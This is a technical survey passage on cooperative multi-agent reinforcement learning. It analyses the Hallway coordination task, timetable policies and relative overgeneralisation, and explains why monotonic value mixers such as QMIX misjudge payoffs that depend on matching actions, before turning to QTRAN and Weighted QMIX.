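| Starting cell | Moves |
|---|---|
| 4 | left, left, left, left |
| 3 | stay, left, left, left |
| 2 | right, left, left, left |
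| 1 | stay, right, left, left |

After the first step, the agent moves right if it has just stayed on cell 1, and moves left otherwise. The network only has to distinguish the first step, which has no previous action, from later steps.

Agents need some memory, though. An agent that follows a deterministic rule based only on its current position takes the same action every time it stands on a given cell. If that action is to stay or turn back, the agent never gets past the cell. It can therefore reach the goal only by walking straight to it, so a team of such agents wins at most 25% of games.

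### What messages add

If the agents saw each other's positions, they could arrive as soon as the more distant one was able to. Their arrival step would be the larger of the two starting distances, which equals $k$ with probability $(2k-1)/16$. The mean is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} k\cdot\frac{2k-1}{16} = \frac{1+6+15+28}{16} = 3.125$$

steps, compared with 4 under the timetable. Messages therefore save 0.875 steps on average and win no additional games. NDQ's signals achieve the whole saving, because each agent walks to its last cell and waits there only if the other has not yet arrived. In the episode described above they saved nothing: A started on cell 4, so the timetable would also have brought both agents to the goal at step 4.

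The agents receive a reward of 10 no matter when they arrive, so saving time matters only because of discounting. Wojtala and colleagues use a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. If a reward at step $k$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$, the timetable is worth 9.70 and the shared-information optimum 9.79. The difference is less than 1%, compared with about 17% in Sensor.

The timetable is also the best decentralised policy. If A's arrival step varies across its four starts, B's arrival step can match A's from at most three of them, so the team loses at least a quarter of its games. The same holds with the roles reversed. To win more than 75% of games, both agents must therefore always arrive at the same fixed step, which cannot be earlier than step 4.

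### Conventions that are hard to leave

A team that wins half its games could win far more, even without messages. It may have settled on an inferior convention, a rule that gets the agents to the goal at the same time from some starting positions but not from others.

Neither agent learns anything useful about the other until the episode ends. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to one arrival step for each starting cell. If $p_A(t)$ and $p_B(t)$ are the probabilities that A and B would arrive at step $t$, the team wins with probability

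$$W = \sum_t p_A(t)\,p_B(t).$$

Five conventions are stable with a discount factor of 0.99, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its own arrival steps while its teammate keeps to the convention. The list covers all cases in which both agents follow the same rule and walk straight to the goal from cell 4.

| Arrival step from cells 1, 2, 3, 4 | Games won |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 25% |
| 2, 2, 3, 4 | 37.5% |
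| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 50% |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | 62.5% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 100% |

Under the convention that wins 50% of the time, B arrives at step 2 half the time and at step 4 half the time. If A starts on cell 1 or 2, it can arrive at either step with an even chance of winning. Discounting makes the earlier win slightly more valuable, so A should arrive at step 2. If A starts on cell 3 or 4, it cannot arrive by step 2, so it should aim for step 4. A's best reply is therefore to follow the convention, and the same is true of B. Without discounting, A would be indifferent between steps 2 and 4 when it starts near the goal, and the convention would be easier to abandon.

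The convention that wins 62.5% of the time is stable even without discounting. B arrives at step 3 from three of its four cells, so an agent that can reach the goal at step 3 has a 75% chance of arriving at the same time as B. Waiting until step 4 lowers that chance to 25%.

A convention that wins more games can be harder to improve on. Under the 50% convention, if A alone switches to step 4 from every start, the team still wins half its games, though some wins come later, and its discounted return falls only from 4.90 to 4.85. B would then gain by switching too, and the team would win every game. Under the 62.5% convention, the same switch by A cuts the win rate to 25% and the discounted return from 6.12 to 2.43, so the team would do much worse until B switched too.

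Random exploration rarely produces matching changes by both agents. At an exploration rate of 5%, an agent with three actions picks a particular action other than its preferred one about once in 60 steps, and both agents do so in the same step about once in 3,600. The replay buffer therefore contains many episodes in which one agent departs from the convention and far fewer in which both do so in a way that would earn a reward.

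Early training also pushes the agents towards the worst convention in the table. Suppose B chooses among its three actions at random, and moving right from its farthest cell leaves it in place. B then arrives at step 1 with probability 8.3%, at step 2 with 5.6%, at step 3 with 4.6% and at step 4 with 4.0%, and the probability keeps falling. A's best reply is to arrive as early as possible from every start, even though waiting would be better with a coordinated teammate. This is relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent prefers an action because it does well on average against a teammate's exploratory behaviour. Once both agents walk straight to the goal, they win 25% of games, and discounting makes that convention stable.

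### What QMIX may have learned

QMIX's score matches the 50% convention, which suggests that the agents may have learned it, but the score alone isn't enough to tell. Wang and colleagues average their results over five runs, and one run that found the full timetable and four that reached 37.5% would also average 50%. The agents may also not have followed any of these conventions consistently.

The mixer may also have contributed to the failure, since on the last cells each agent's best move depends on what its teammate does in the same step. But NDQ won every game with a similar mixer, so agents can succeed with such a mixer if they can signal to each other.

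Arrival times would help distinguish these explanations. A team with the 50% convention wins exactly when both agents start in cells 1–2 or both start in cells 3–4. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the later papers discussed below report arrival times or describe the policy that QMIX learned. Whichever explanation is right, QMIX fell well short of the decentralised optimum in Hallway.

### Longer corridors and more agents

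Most researchers have since used Hallway to test methods in which agents communicate, and they have made it harder by adding agents and varying the corridor lengths. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses three agents in corridors of 4, 6 and 10 cells. Wojtala and colleagues use lengths of 2, 6 and 10. Zuo and colleagues use four agents, lengths of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a limit of 20 steps. *M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four lengths. In each version, all the agents must reach the goal in the same step.

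The agents can still win every game by following a timetable. If the longest corridor has $L$ cells, an agent that starts on cell $i$ waits $L-i$ steps and then walks to the goal, so every agent arrives at step $L$. The table compares this policy with walking straight to the goal and with a team whose members see one another's positions. In all three cases, each agent starts on a random cell of its corridor.

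| Corridor lengths | Games won by walking straight | Arrival under the timetable | Mean arrival with shared positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 25% | step 4 | 3.1 |
| 2, 6, 10 | 1.7% | step 10 | 6.1 |
| 4, 6, 10 | 1.7% | step 10 | 6.2 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.2% | step 10 | 6.8 |

Messages save more time here, between three and four steps on average, but agents that use them still win no games that they would lose by following a timetable. With corridors of 2, 6 and 10 cells, the saving raises the discounted value of a win from about 0.91 to 0.95 per unit of reward.

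Learning becomes much harder, because random behaviour almost never earns a reward. In the original task, two agents moving at random win about 2% of games. With four agents and corridors of 4, 6, 8 and 10 cells, the chance that all of them arrive at step 1 is

$$\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{18}\cdot\frac{1}{24}\cdot\frac{1}{30} = \frac{1}{155{,}520},$$

and no later step is more likely. Over 20 steps the team wins fewer than one game in 7,000. A learner that sees so few wins has little evidence that waiting is ever useful.

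Inferior conventions become more numerous too. In the 2, 6, 10 version, suppose the agents meet at step $T$ whenever all three can get there in time, and otherwise walk straight to the goal when they start too far away. The agent with the shortest corridor always arrives at step $T$, so the team wins with probability

$$W(T) = \begin{cases} T^2/60 & \text{if } 2 \le T \le 6 \\ T/10 & \text{if } 6 \le T \le 10 \end{cases}$$

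The team wins 6.7% of games by meeting at step 2, 15% at step 3, and 60% at step 6. No agent can raise the win rate by changing only its own arrival step, because the other two would still be aiming for step $T$. All three have to change together to meet one step later and win more often. In Wojtala and colleagues' tests, QMIX won 9.7% of games, more than the team would win by walking straight but far below 100%.

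Wojtala and colleagues' description of the task lists moves to the left and right but no option to stay. An agent that had to change cells at every step could arrive only after an even number of steps from an even cell, or an odd number from an odd cell. With random starts, the three agents would all start on even cells or all start on odd cells only a quarter of the time, so no team could win more than 25% of games, even with messages. Wojtala and colleagues report much higher win rates, so either their software lets agents stand still or the starting positions are not fully random.

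### Groups that must arrive at different times

Some versions divide the agents into groups and require the groups to arrive at different times. In Guan and colleagues' version, one group has corridors of 3 and 5 cells and the other has corridors of 4, 6 and 10. The team receives a reward of 1 when a group's agents arrive together, but loses 0.5 if both groups arrive in the same step. Zuo and colleagues use seven agents, with corridors of 3, 5 and 7 cells in one group and 4, 6, 8 and 10 in the other. If both groups arrive at once, the team receives a penalty and the episode continues. Sun and colleagues use the same seven corridors.

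Each group can have its own timetable. In Guan and colleagues' setup, the groups could arrive at steps 5 and 10, which would earn the full 2 points every time. In the seven-agent versions, they could arrive at steps 7 and 10.

*Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) introduces a larger version with twelve agents. If several groups try to enter the goal in the same step, they all stay where they are and the team loses 0.5 for each group. The groups can avoid this by following a timetable in which the first enters at step $L$, the next at $L+1$ and so on, where $L$ is again the length of the longest corridor. Twelve agents make at most six groups of two or more, so the last group would arrive by step $L+5$, well within the original task's limit of $L+10$ steps.

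In the grouped versions, each agent must also know which group it belongs to, or have other information that determines its arrival step. If all agents follow the same rule and see only their position within their corridor, an agent that starts on cell 1 arrives at the same step whichever group it is in. For a group to arrive together from every combination of starts, all its members must arrive at that step, wherever they start. Both groups would then arrive at once, and the team would receive the penalty.

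An agent with its own network can learn its group's timetable without seeing an identifier. If all the agents share one network, they need either an identifier as an input or observations that differ between groups. Wojtala and colleagues feed an embedding of each agent's identity into its network, although their version has only one group. The other descriptions do not specify whether an agent's identity is part of its observation. Without this information, a message-free method with a shared network could fail on a grouped version because its agents cannot tell which group they are in, a problem unrelated to learning or to their teammates' positions.

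### Does the task need communication?

Several papers treat Hallway as a task that agents cannot solve without messages. Guan and colleagues write that "frequent communications are required for good performance", and cite QMIX's failure as evidence. Zuo and colleagues say that agents must coordinate through communication because each observes only its own position. The timetable is a counterexample to both claims about the task, at least when agents can remember the time and, in the grouped versions, know their group. The tests show only that the message-free learners in them did not find a good policy.

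Guan and colleagues also compared methods that learned only from stored episodes. On episodes from an expert team in the 4, 6, 10 version, a method without messages won 0.25% of games, less than the 1.7% a team wins by walking straight to the goal. With their communication method added, it won 100%. The choice of expert weakens this result as evidence for messages. Since QMIX failed on this version, the expert team probably communicated. Its members would then have timed their arrival according to where their teammates started, so the stored episodes would contain no fixed timetable to learn, and a method that stays close to its data could hardly discover one.

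Zuo and colleagues' results suggest that agents need far fewer messages than a shared view of all positions would require. Their method trains a team with unlimited communication, then removes the messages that add little to its expected return. It reached a 100% win rate after cutting communication by 99% in the four-agent version and by 90% in the grouped one. Four agents can broadcast at most 80 times in 20 steps, so a 99% cut leaves fewer than one broadcast per game on average. (Their appendix gives a slightly higher communication rate of 2 to 3%, or about two broadcasts in the longest games.) Deleting messages at random lowered the win rate, so the agents had not learned a complete timetable.

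Communication does not guarantee success either. Sun and colleagues report that many methods do poorly or fail to learn on Hallway, and they point to the sparse reward. Two of the communicating methods they tested did no better than their counterparts without messages. A useful message can make the task easier to learn, as NDQ's signals did, because an agent on its last cell can react to it instead of counting steps. But the agents still have to learn what the messages mean and find the reward often enough to connect it with using them.

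Wojtala and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that messages during play are unnecessary. None of the thirteen message-free algorithms they tested solved the 2, 6, 10 version, but their own method, which lets agents share information only during training, won 80.4% of games.

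## Payoffs that depend on matching actions, and why monotonic mixers misjudge them

QMIX's losses in Hallway, which missing information does not explain, might come from the payoffs. An agent next to the goal should move onto it only if its teammate does so in the same timestep. VDN and QMIX have trouble with payoffs like this even when every agent sees the full state.

### One step from the goal

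Suppose both Hallway agents stand on the last cell of their corridors, and each can go or wait. If both go, the team earns 10. If only one goes, the episode ends and the team earns nothing. If both wait, they can still go together one step later, which is worth $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$ with a discount factor of 0.99.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 10 | 0 |
| A waits | 0 | 9.9 |

A should go if B goes and wait if B waits, but no monotonic mixer can represent both preferences. If A's utility for going is at least as high as its utility for waiting, then when B waits, the mixer must value "A goes" at least as highly as "A waits", although the true values are 0 and 9.9. If A's utility for waiting is higher, then when B goes, the mixer must value "A waits" at least as highly as "A goes", although the true values are 0 and 10.

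Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) define this formally in *MAVEN*. A joint value function is nonmonotonic if, for some agent, there are two combinations of teammates' actions such that no single ranking of the agent's own actions is correct for both. They add that with full observability and enough capacity, separate utilities can always pick out the best joint action. So if a team with both fails on such payoffs, the cause is the mixer or the training.

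VDN has to fit the table with a sum. Under uniform exploration all four joint actions are equally common, and the least-squares fit is easy to compute. Going averages 5 over the teammate's two actions, waiting averages 4.95, and the whole table averages 4.975. The fitted value of a joint action is the two agents' averages added together, minus 4.975:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 5.025 | 4.975 |
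| A waits | 4.975 | 4.925 |

A mismatch lowers the payoff by about 10 in the real table. The fitted table barely reflects this need to match, because changing one agent's action changes the value by only 0.05, and going is always slightly better.

QMIX can fit the payoffs more closely than a sum can, but its best fits have nearly equal errors. The table below gives the best monotonic fit and its total squared error for each way the agents might rank their actions.

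| Agents' preferences | Both go | Only A goes | Only B goes | Both wait | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer going | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 65.3 |
| A prefers going, B waiting | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 | 66.0 |
| Both prefer waiting | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 66.7 |

The best fit leads to the right joint action. But the fit in the middle row, in which A goes alone and the team earns nothing, has an error only 1% larger, so a slight imbalance in the training data could make it the best fit.

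### Penalties for acting alone

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a harsher game that has become a standard test. Two agents each pick A, B or C. The team earns 8 if both pick A, loses 12 if only one does, and gets 0 otherwise.

If the teammate picks at random, A averages $(8-12-12)/3 \approx -5.3$, while B and C each average $(-12+0+0)/3 = -4$. An agent that judges actions by these averages will avoid A, although A is the best choice when the teammate also picks it. This is relative overgeneralisation, which also pushed the Hallway agents towards arriving early.

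Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on the game for 20,000 steps of completely random exploration. VDN valued the best joint action at −5.42, lower than any other joint action. QMIX valued it at −8.08 and valued joint actions in which neither agent chose A at about 0. Both teams earned 0 instead of 8.

The effect does not depend on penalties. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give this example:

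| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The averages are 3.3 for a, 3.7 for b and 4.3 for c, so the agents settle on c and earn 7. Judging each action by its best result instead of its average would lead them to a, but that rule misjudges actions when rewards are noisy.

Wei and Luke also write that relative overgeneralisation needs at least three actions per agent. Two actions are not enough when two agents each face a random teammate. If the best joint action (a, a) has payoff $M$, the inferior (b, b) has payoff $N$, and the two mismatches have payoffs $y$ and $z$, then both agents prefer b on average only if $N+z > M+y$ and $N+y > M+z$. Adding these inequalities gives $N > M$, which contradicts (a, a) being the best joint action.

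With three agents, though, two actions are enough to cause this failure. Suppose the team earns 10 if all three join in, −12 if exactly two do, 0 if one does and 1 if nobody does. If each agent's teammates are equally likely to join or stay out, joining averages −3.5 and staying out averages −2.75, so all three stay out.

The last-cell table has two agents and two actions, so it does not produce relative overgeneralisation against a random teammate, but the full Hallway task does because each agent effectively chooses among many arrival steps over an episode.

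Agents can also improve a little and then get stuck. In the Climb Game, another three-action game where (A, A) is best, learners that judge actions by their average payoff first settle on (C, C), according to *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Through occasional exploration, one agent then discovers that B is better against C, and the other switches to B too. They stop at (B, B) because neither can gain by changing alone. Researchers have long known about such outcomes. Claus and Boutilier studied how a game's structure and the exploration strategy affect where Q-learners end up in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*.

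Larger tasks show the same behaviour. Son and colleagues used a hunting game in which the team receives a reward of 1 if at least two predators catch a prey together and a penalty if one catches it alone. With a penalty of 0.5, predators trained with VDN or QMIX learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, the predators learned to run away from the prey.

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) reports that QMIX never reached a positive score in a version of the game with eight predators and a penalty of 2. Two actor-critic methods, MADDPG and MASAC, also never reached one, and neither did QPLEX, which places no restriction on the joint values it can represent. The monotonic mixer therefore cannot be the only obstacle in that game.

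### QMIX as a projection

*Weighted QMIX* separates QMIX's training into two operations. The algorithm computes a target for every joint action, as ordinary Q-learning does, and then replaces the table of targets with the closest table that a monotonic mixer can produce. If $\mathcal{Q}^{mix}$ is the set of monotonic tables, the second operation is the projection

$$\Pi Q = \arg\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^{mix}} \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \big(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - q(s,\mathbf{a})\big)^2$$

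The analysis assumes that agents see the full state, that training covers every joint action equally, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Any remaining error therefore comes from the monotonic form.

The closest monotonic table need not be unique. If the payoffs are 1 for matching actions and 0 for mismatched ones, Rashid and colleagues list two equally good fits, one for each way of matching. Two other tables have the same squared error of $2/3$, but with those the agents choose mismatched actions.

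They also argue that the projection can pick the wrong joint action, and use Son and colleagues' penalty game as the example. The fit they list has −12 for (A, A) and the true payoffs everywhere else. But it is not the closest monotonic fit, as the squared errors show:

| | Both pick A | One picks A | Neither picks A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 | |
| Closest sum | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 | 455 |
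| Fit listed in *Weighted QMIX* | −12 | −12 | 0 | 400 |
| Best fit if both agents rank A last | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 |
| Best fit if both agents rank A first | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

No other ranking of the actions gives an error below 288, so an exact projection would choose (A, A) and the team would earn 8. In Son and colleagues' experiment, the QMIX team learned values of −8.08 and about 0, which almost exactly match the fit with an error of 320.

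Gradient descent can get stuck there. An agent's ranking can change only by passing through a tie between A and another action. At a tie, the mixer must give both actions the same values, which makes the squared error at least 344. Small steps that reduce the error will not cross that barrier. QMIX therefore fails on this game because of how it is trained, though the monotonic form creates the barrier.

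The general claim in *Weighted QMIX* is still correct. Mahajan and colleagues give a game in which even the exact projection goes wrong:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A monotonic fit in which both agents prefer C has a squared error of 66.8, while the best fit in which both prefer A has an error of 120. The projection misses the best joint action because fitting the other eight entries reduces the total error more. The lost payoff here is only 0.4, but Mahajan and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for any best payoff up to 15. When they trained QMIX on the game with uniform exploration, its estimates were 11.87 for (C, C) and 6.08 for (A, A).

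### The fit depends on what the team tries

In real training, QMIX learns from a replay buffer, so each joint action counts in proportion to how often the team took it, rather than equally. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this weighting in its analysis of where training can settle.

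Suppose each agent in the last-cell table goes only one time in twenty. The data then contain 38 solo arrivals for every joint one. The best monotonic fit gives "both wait" its correct value of 9.9 and gives the other three joint actions the same value, about 0.26. Going together is worth 10 and appears in the data, but the fit averages it with the far more frequent solo arrivals.

The same dependence can trap a team in the penalty game. Let $p$ be the probability that a teammate picks A. For an agent in a VDN team, A averages $20p - 12$ and B averages $-12p$, so training favours A only if $p > 0.375$. If the team currently prefers B, its members pick A only when exploring, so $p$ is at most $1/3$ and the team won't move to (A, A) at any exploration rate. If the team already prefers A, it will keep doing so at any exploration rate below about 94%.

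For games like the one with 10.4 in the corner, Mahajan and colleagues bound the probability that QMIX learns the inferior action. They conclude that, for a fixed training time, more exploration makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action. They also tested QMIX on a ten-step game whose first state has nonmonotonic payoffs. Its return stayed at 10, while the best possible return was 13.

Son and colleagues saw a related effect in a resource-sharing task, where ten agents each choose a usage level from 0 to 9 and the team does best at a certain total. VDN and QMIX both found the optimum when exploration declined over time, but did much worse when the agents explored completely at random throughout. With declining exploration, most of the data came from joint actions near the team's current choice, where a crude fit was good enough.

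Longer exploration hurt QMIX on one StarCraft map and helped it on another. *Weighted QMIX* reports that on a map with 24 agents, QMIX failed when the exploration period grew from 50,000 to a million steps, while variants that gave more weight to promising joint actions solved the map under either schedule. But on the map corridor, QMIX with the longer exploration period was the only one of the original methods to win any games. More exploration gives the team a chance to find good joint actions, but it also fills the replay buffer with bad ones that the mixer must fit.

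### What happens over many rounds of fitting

A one-step game needs only one fit, but in a longer task each fit supplies the targets for the next, so errors can accumulate. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren et al., 2020) studies this with factored fitted Q-iteration, an idealised version of the training loop. Each round computes the usual Q-learning targets $y$ from a data set of transitions and the previous round's estimate, then finds the exact least-squares fit within a chosen class of factored functions.

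For additive factorisation, they derive the fit in closed form. When every agent sees the state $s$, it is

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[y(s,\mathbf{a})\big] + w_i(s)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions, and both averages follow the frequencies in the data. The terms $w_i(s)$ are arbitrary but add up to zero over the agents, so they affect neither the joint value nor anyone's choice. The formula holds if the agents chose their actions independently of one another and tried every action.

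The first term is the result of agent $i$'s action, averaged over whatever its teammates did. This average causes relative overgeneralisation. The second term is a baseline, the average result of the whole team's behaviour. In the last-cell table, going gets $5 - 4.975/2 = 2.5125$ and waiting gets 2.4625, which add up to the fitted values above.

Wang, Ren and colleagues compare this with the difference rewards used in some policy-gradient methods, which subtract the full baseline. The factor $(n-1)/n$ matters for Q-learning because the utilities must add up to the team's value. If every joint action earns the same reward, each agent receives an equal share of it instead of zero.

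Repeated additive fitting can diverge. In their example, two agents with two actions each start in a state where joint action (1, 1) earns 1 and every other joint action earns nothing. The team stays in this state unless both agents pick action 2, which moves it permanently to a state with no rewards. If $V$ is the current estimate for the first state and the worthless state has value 0, the targets are $1+\gamma V$ for (1, 1), $\gamma V$ for each mismatch and 0 for (2, 2). Under uniform data, the closed form gives a new estimate of

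$$V' = 0.75 + 1.25\,\gamma V$$

The correct update is $V' = 1 + \gamma V$. With $\gamma$ above 0.8, the factor $1.25\gamma$ exceeds 1 and the estimate grows without limit. VDN diverged on this task as well. The task's payoffs are monotonic, since action 1 is never worse than action 2, so additive factorisation can fail even where QMIX's form would fit.

Training on data from the team's own behaviour makes the updates more stable. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that if agents follow their current policy and explore rarely enough, additive fitting has at least one fixed point that yields the optimal policy. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where the true value is 100, the same calculation settles at about 133 if each agent picks its action at random 10% of the time, and at about 100.2 if each does so 1% of the time.

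However, the guarantee covers only teams that are already close to the optimal policy, which excludes a team that prefers B in the penalty game.

With the full IGM class, which contains every joint value function that satisfies IGM, repeated fitting converges to the optimal values from any starting point, as long as the data cover all joint actions. It converges because this class can fit any table of targets exactly. $Q_{tot}$ can equal the table, while each agent's utility is 1 for its part of the best joint action and 0 for its other actions. Each round is therefore an ordinary Q-learning update with no fitting error.

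QPLEX is designed to cover this class, but it failed on the eight-predator game. The theorem assumes exact fits and complete data, which a neural network doesn't have during training.

### Partial observability makes the averages worse

These theorems also assume that each agent's latest observation reveals the underlying state. Agents may see different, noisy versions of the state, but the same observation can never come from two different states. Wang, Ren and colleagues make this assumption because an optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP with no time limit is not computable in general, so without it no algorithm could have a strong guarantee. To satisfy it in their StarCraft experiments, they attach the full state to every agent's observation.

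Sensor and Hallway both violate it. The convergence proof for the full IGM class then breaks down, because the decomposition can be lossy.

Additive fitting still has a solution, but a less tidy one. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,y - \sum_{j\neq i} Q_j(h_j,a_j)\ \Big|\ h_i,a_i\Big]$$

The average is now over everything agent $i$ cannot see: the state, its teammates' histories and the actions they took. Teammates' histories may be correlated with the agent's own, so the equations for different agents have to be solved together. Wang, Ren and colleagues show that a general closed form is unlikely to exist without their assumption about observations.

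In Hallway, averaging over a teammate's hidden position helps make early arrival look best. Suppose A starts on its last cell, next to the goal, while B still moves at random from one of its four cells. The table gives A's expected reward if it moves to the goal immediately and if it waits one step first.

| B's starting cell | A goes at once | A waits one step, then goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.10 |
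| 2 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Going at once is better from only one of B's four cells, but by enough to win on average, so A learns to go.

QMIX's mixer receives B's position during training, but Rashid and colleagues point out that a monotonic mixer cannot represent the correct values if an agent's utility ranks its actions wrongly for the true state.

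## More expressive mixing networks

If the monotonic form limits QMIX, a mixer that can express more payoffs should do better. Researchers have proposed such mixers since 2019, and in 2025 one group dropped the constraint altogether. The penalty game from the previous section, which pays 8 if both agents pick A, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise, is a convenient common test for them. Numbers below for this game without a cited source are calculations, not experimental results. The calculations assume that all nine joint actions count equally in the data and that training finds the best fit the mixer allows.

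### QTRAN: a ceiling on the joint value

QTRAN learns the joint value and the agents' utilities separately. One network, $Q_{jt}$, estimates the value of a joint action given the joint history, with no monotonicity constraint. The agents act on their utilities $Q_i$ as usual. A third network outputs a number $V_{jt}(\mathbf{h})$ that depends on the joint history but not on the actions. If $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the joint action made up of each agent's highest-utility action, Son and colleagues require

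$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) + V_{jt}(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum of utilities, shifted by $V_{jt}$, is therefore a ceiling that lies on or above the joint value everywhere and touches it at the agents' own choice. IGM follows in one line:

$$Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \le \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) + V_{jt}(\mathbf{h}) \le \sum_i Q_i(h_i,\bar{a}_i) + V_{jt}(\mathbf{h}) = Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h},\bar{\mathbf{a}})$$

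Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the usual temporal-difference error for $Q_{jt}$, with the target $r + \gamma Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}',\bar{\mathbf{a}}')$, which can be computed without searching the joint actions. The second is the squared gap between the ceiling and $Q_{jt}$ at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. The third penalises the ceiling only when it falls below $Q_{jt}$ at the joint action in the data. The last two losses hold $Q_{jt}$ fixed, so the utilities adapt to the joint value.

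In the penalty game, utilities of 4 for A and 0 for B and C satisfy the conditions with $V_{jt} = 0$. The ceiling is then 8 if both agents pick A, 4 if one does and 0 if neither does. The ceiling overestimates the payoff of −12 by 16, but both agents still prefer A. If both preferred B, the conditions could not hold, because the ceiling would have to equal 0 at (B, B) and be at least 8 at (A, A), yet it must be at least as high at (B, B) as at (A, A). Son and colleagues report that QTRAN found (A, A) in this game.

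Amato points out that the proofs in the QTRAN paper show only that the method satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every joint value that does. It can in fact represent all of them when the task is finite and each joint history has a single best joint action. If some set of utilities picks out all the best joint actions, multiplying those utilities by a small enough positive constant flattens the ceiling until it lies above the values of all the other joint actions.

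But the utilities must identify the best joint action at *every* joint history, and partial observability can make that impossible, as it does for sensor 1 in the Sensor task. Son and colleagues added $V_{jt}$ to correct for partial observability, but it adds the same amount to the value of every joint action, and the agents do not have access to it when they act.

QTRAN needs three networks during training and two extra loss weights. To reduce computation, Son and colleagues build $Q_{jt}$ from summed features of the agents' networks, which they acknowledge limits its expressive power. Because QTRAN enforces its conditions only through losses, how well the agents' choices match $Q_{jt}$ depends on how close training brings those losses to zero. According to Amato, QTRAN can outperform VDN and QMIX in some domains, but more recent methods often do better.

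### Weighted QMIX: choosing which errors matter

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer and changes the projection that fits it to the targets. Rashid and colleagues reason that a team needs an accurate value for the best joint action, while the others only have to come out lower. Their projection minimises

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} w(s,\mathbf{a})\,\big(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})\big)^2$$

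They propose two rules for the weights, each with a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

- Central weighting sets $w = 1$ for the best joint action and $w = \alpha$ for all others.
- Optimistic weighting sets $w = 1$ wherever $Q_{tot}$ is below $Q$, and $w = \alpha$ elsewhere. A joint action that the mixer underestimates might turn out to be the best one.

With equal weights, the right and wrong rankings in the penalty game had similar errors. Either rule with $\alpha = 0.1$ separates them clearly:

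| Weights | Error if both agents rank A first | Error if both rank A last |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in QMIX | 288 | 320 |
| Central | 29 | 116 |
| Optimistic | 52 | 116 |

The weights also remove the barrier that can trap QMIX in this game. When $\alpha$ is below 1/6, the best fit that ranks A last gives all nine joint actions the same value. From there, raising the value of (A, A) reduces the error immediately.

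Rashid and colleagues state that for small enough $\alpha$, the weighted projection always has the same best joint action as $Q$. Tao and colleagues, however, give a payoff table in which a team that already plays the best joint action will leave it whatever the value of $\alpha$. The two results conflict because of ties, as this smaller game shows:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
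| Agent 1 picks A | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 3 | 3 |

If agent 1 ranks A first, the mixer has to give A at least as high a value as B when agent 2 picks B, and the weighted error is at least $4.5\alpha$. If agent 1 ranks B first, the mixer only has to give both of agent 1's actions the same value when agent 2 picks A. The weighted error is then $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is smaller for every $\alpha$. In the resulting table, (A, A) ties with (B, A) for the highest value, so the theorem holds in the weak sense that no joint action has a higher value than (A, A). But agent 1's utility is higher for B, so the team earns 3 instead of 4. Optimistic weighting has the same problem here.

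Both rules need a $Q$ to compare with, so the method trains a second, unrestricted estimate $\hat{Q}^*$. This estimate has its own agent networks and a mixer without the sign constraint, which roughly doubles the networks in training. The targets are $r + \gamma \hat{Q}^*(s',\bar{\mathbf{a}}')$, where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}'$ contains each agent's highest-utility action. Finding the best joint action for central weighting would take a full search, so the practical version gives full weight to the team's current choice and to any joint action with a higher $\hat{Q}^*$ value. The method therefore depends on the accuracy of $\hat{Q}^*$, and optimism can also mislead a team when rewards are noisy.

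### Qatten: weights from attention

Qatten, introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2020, combines the utilities in a weighted sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i w_i(\mathbf{h})\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w_i(\mathbf{h}) > 0$$

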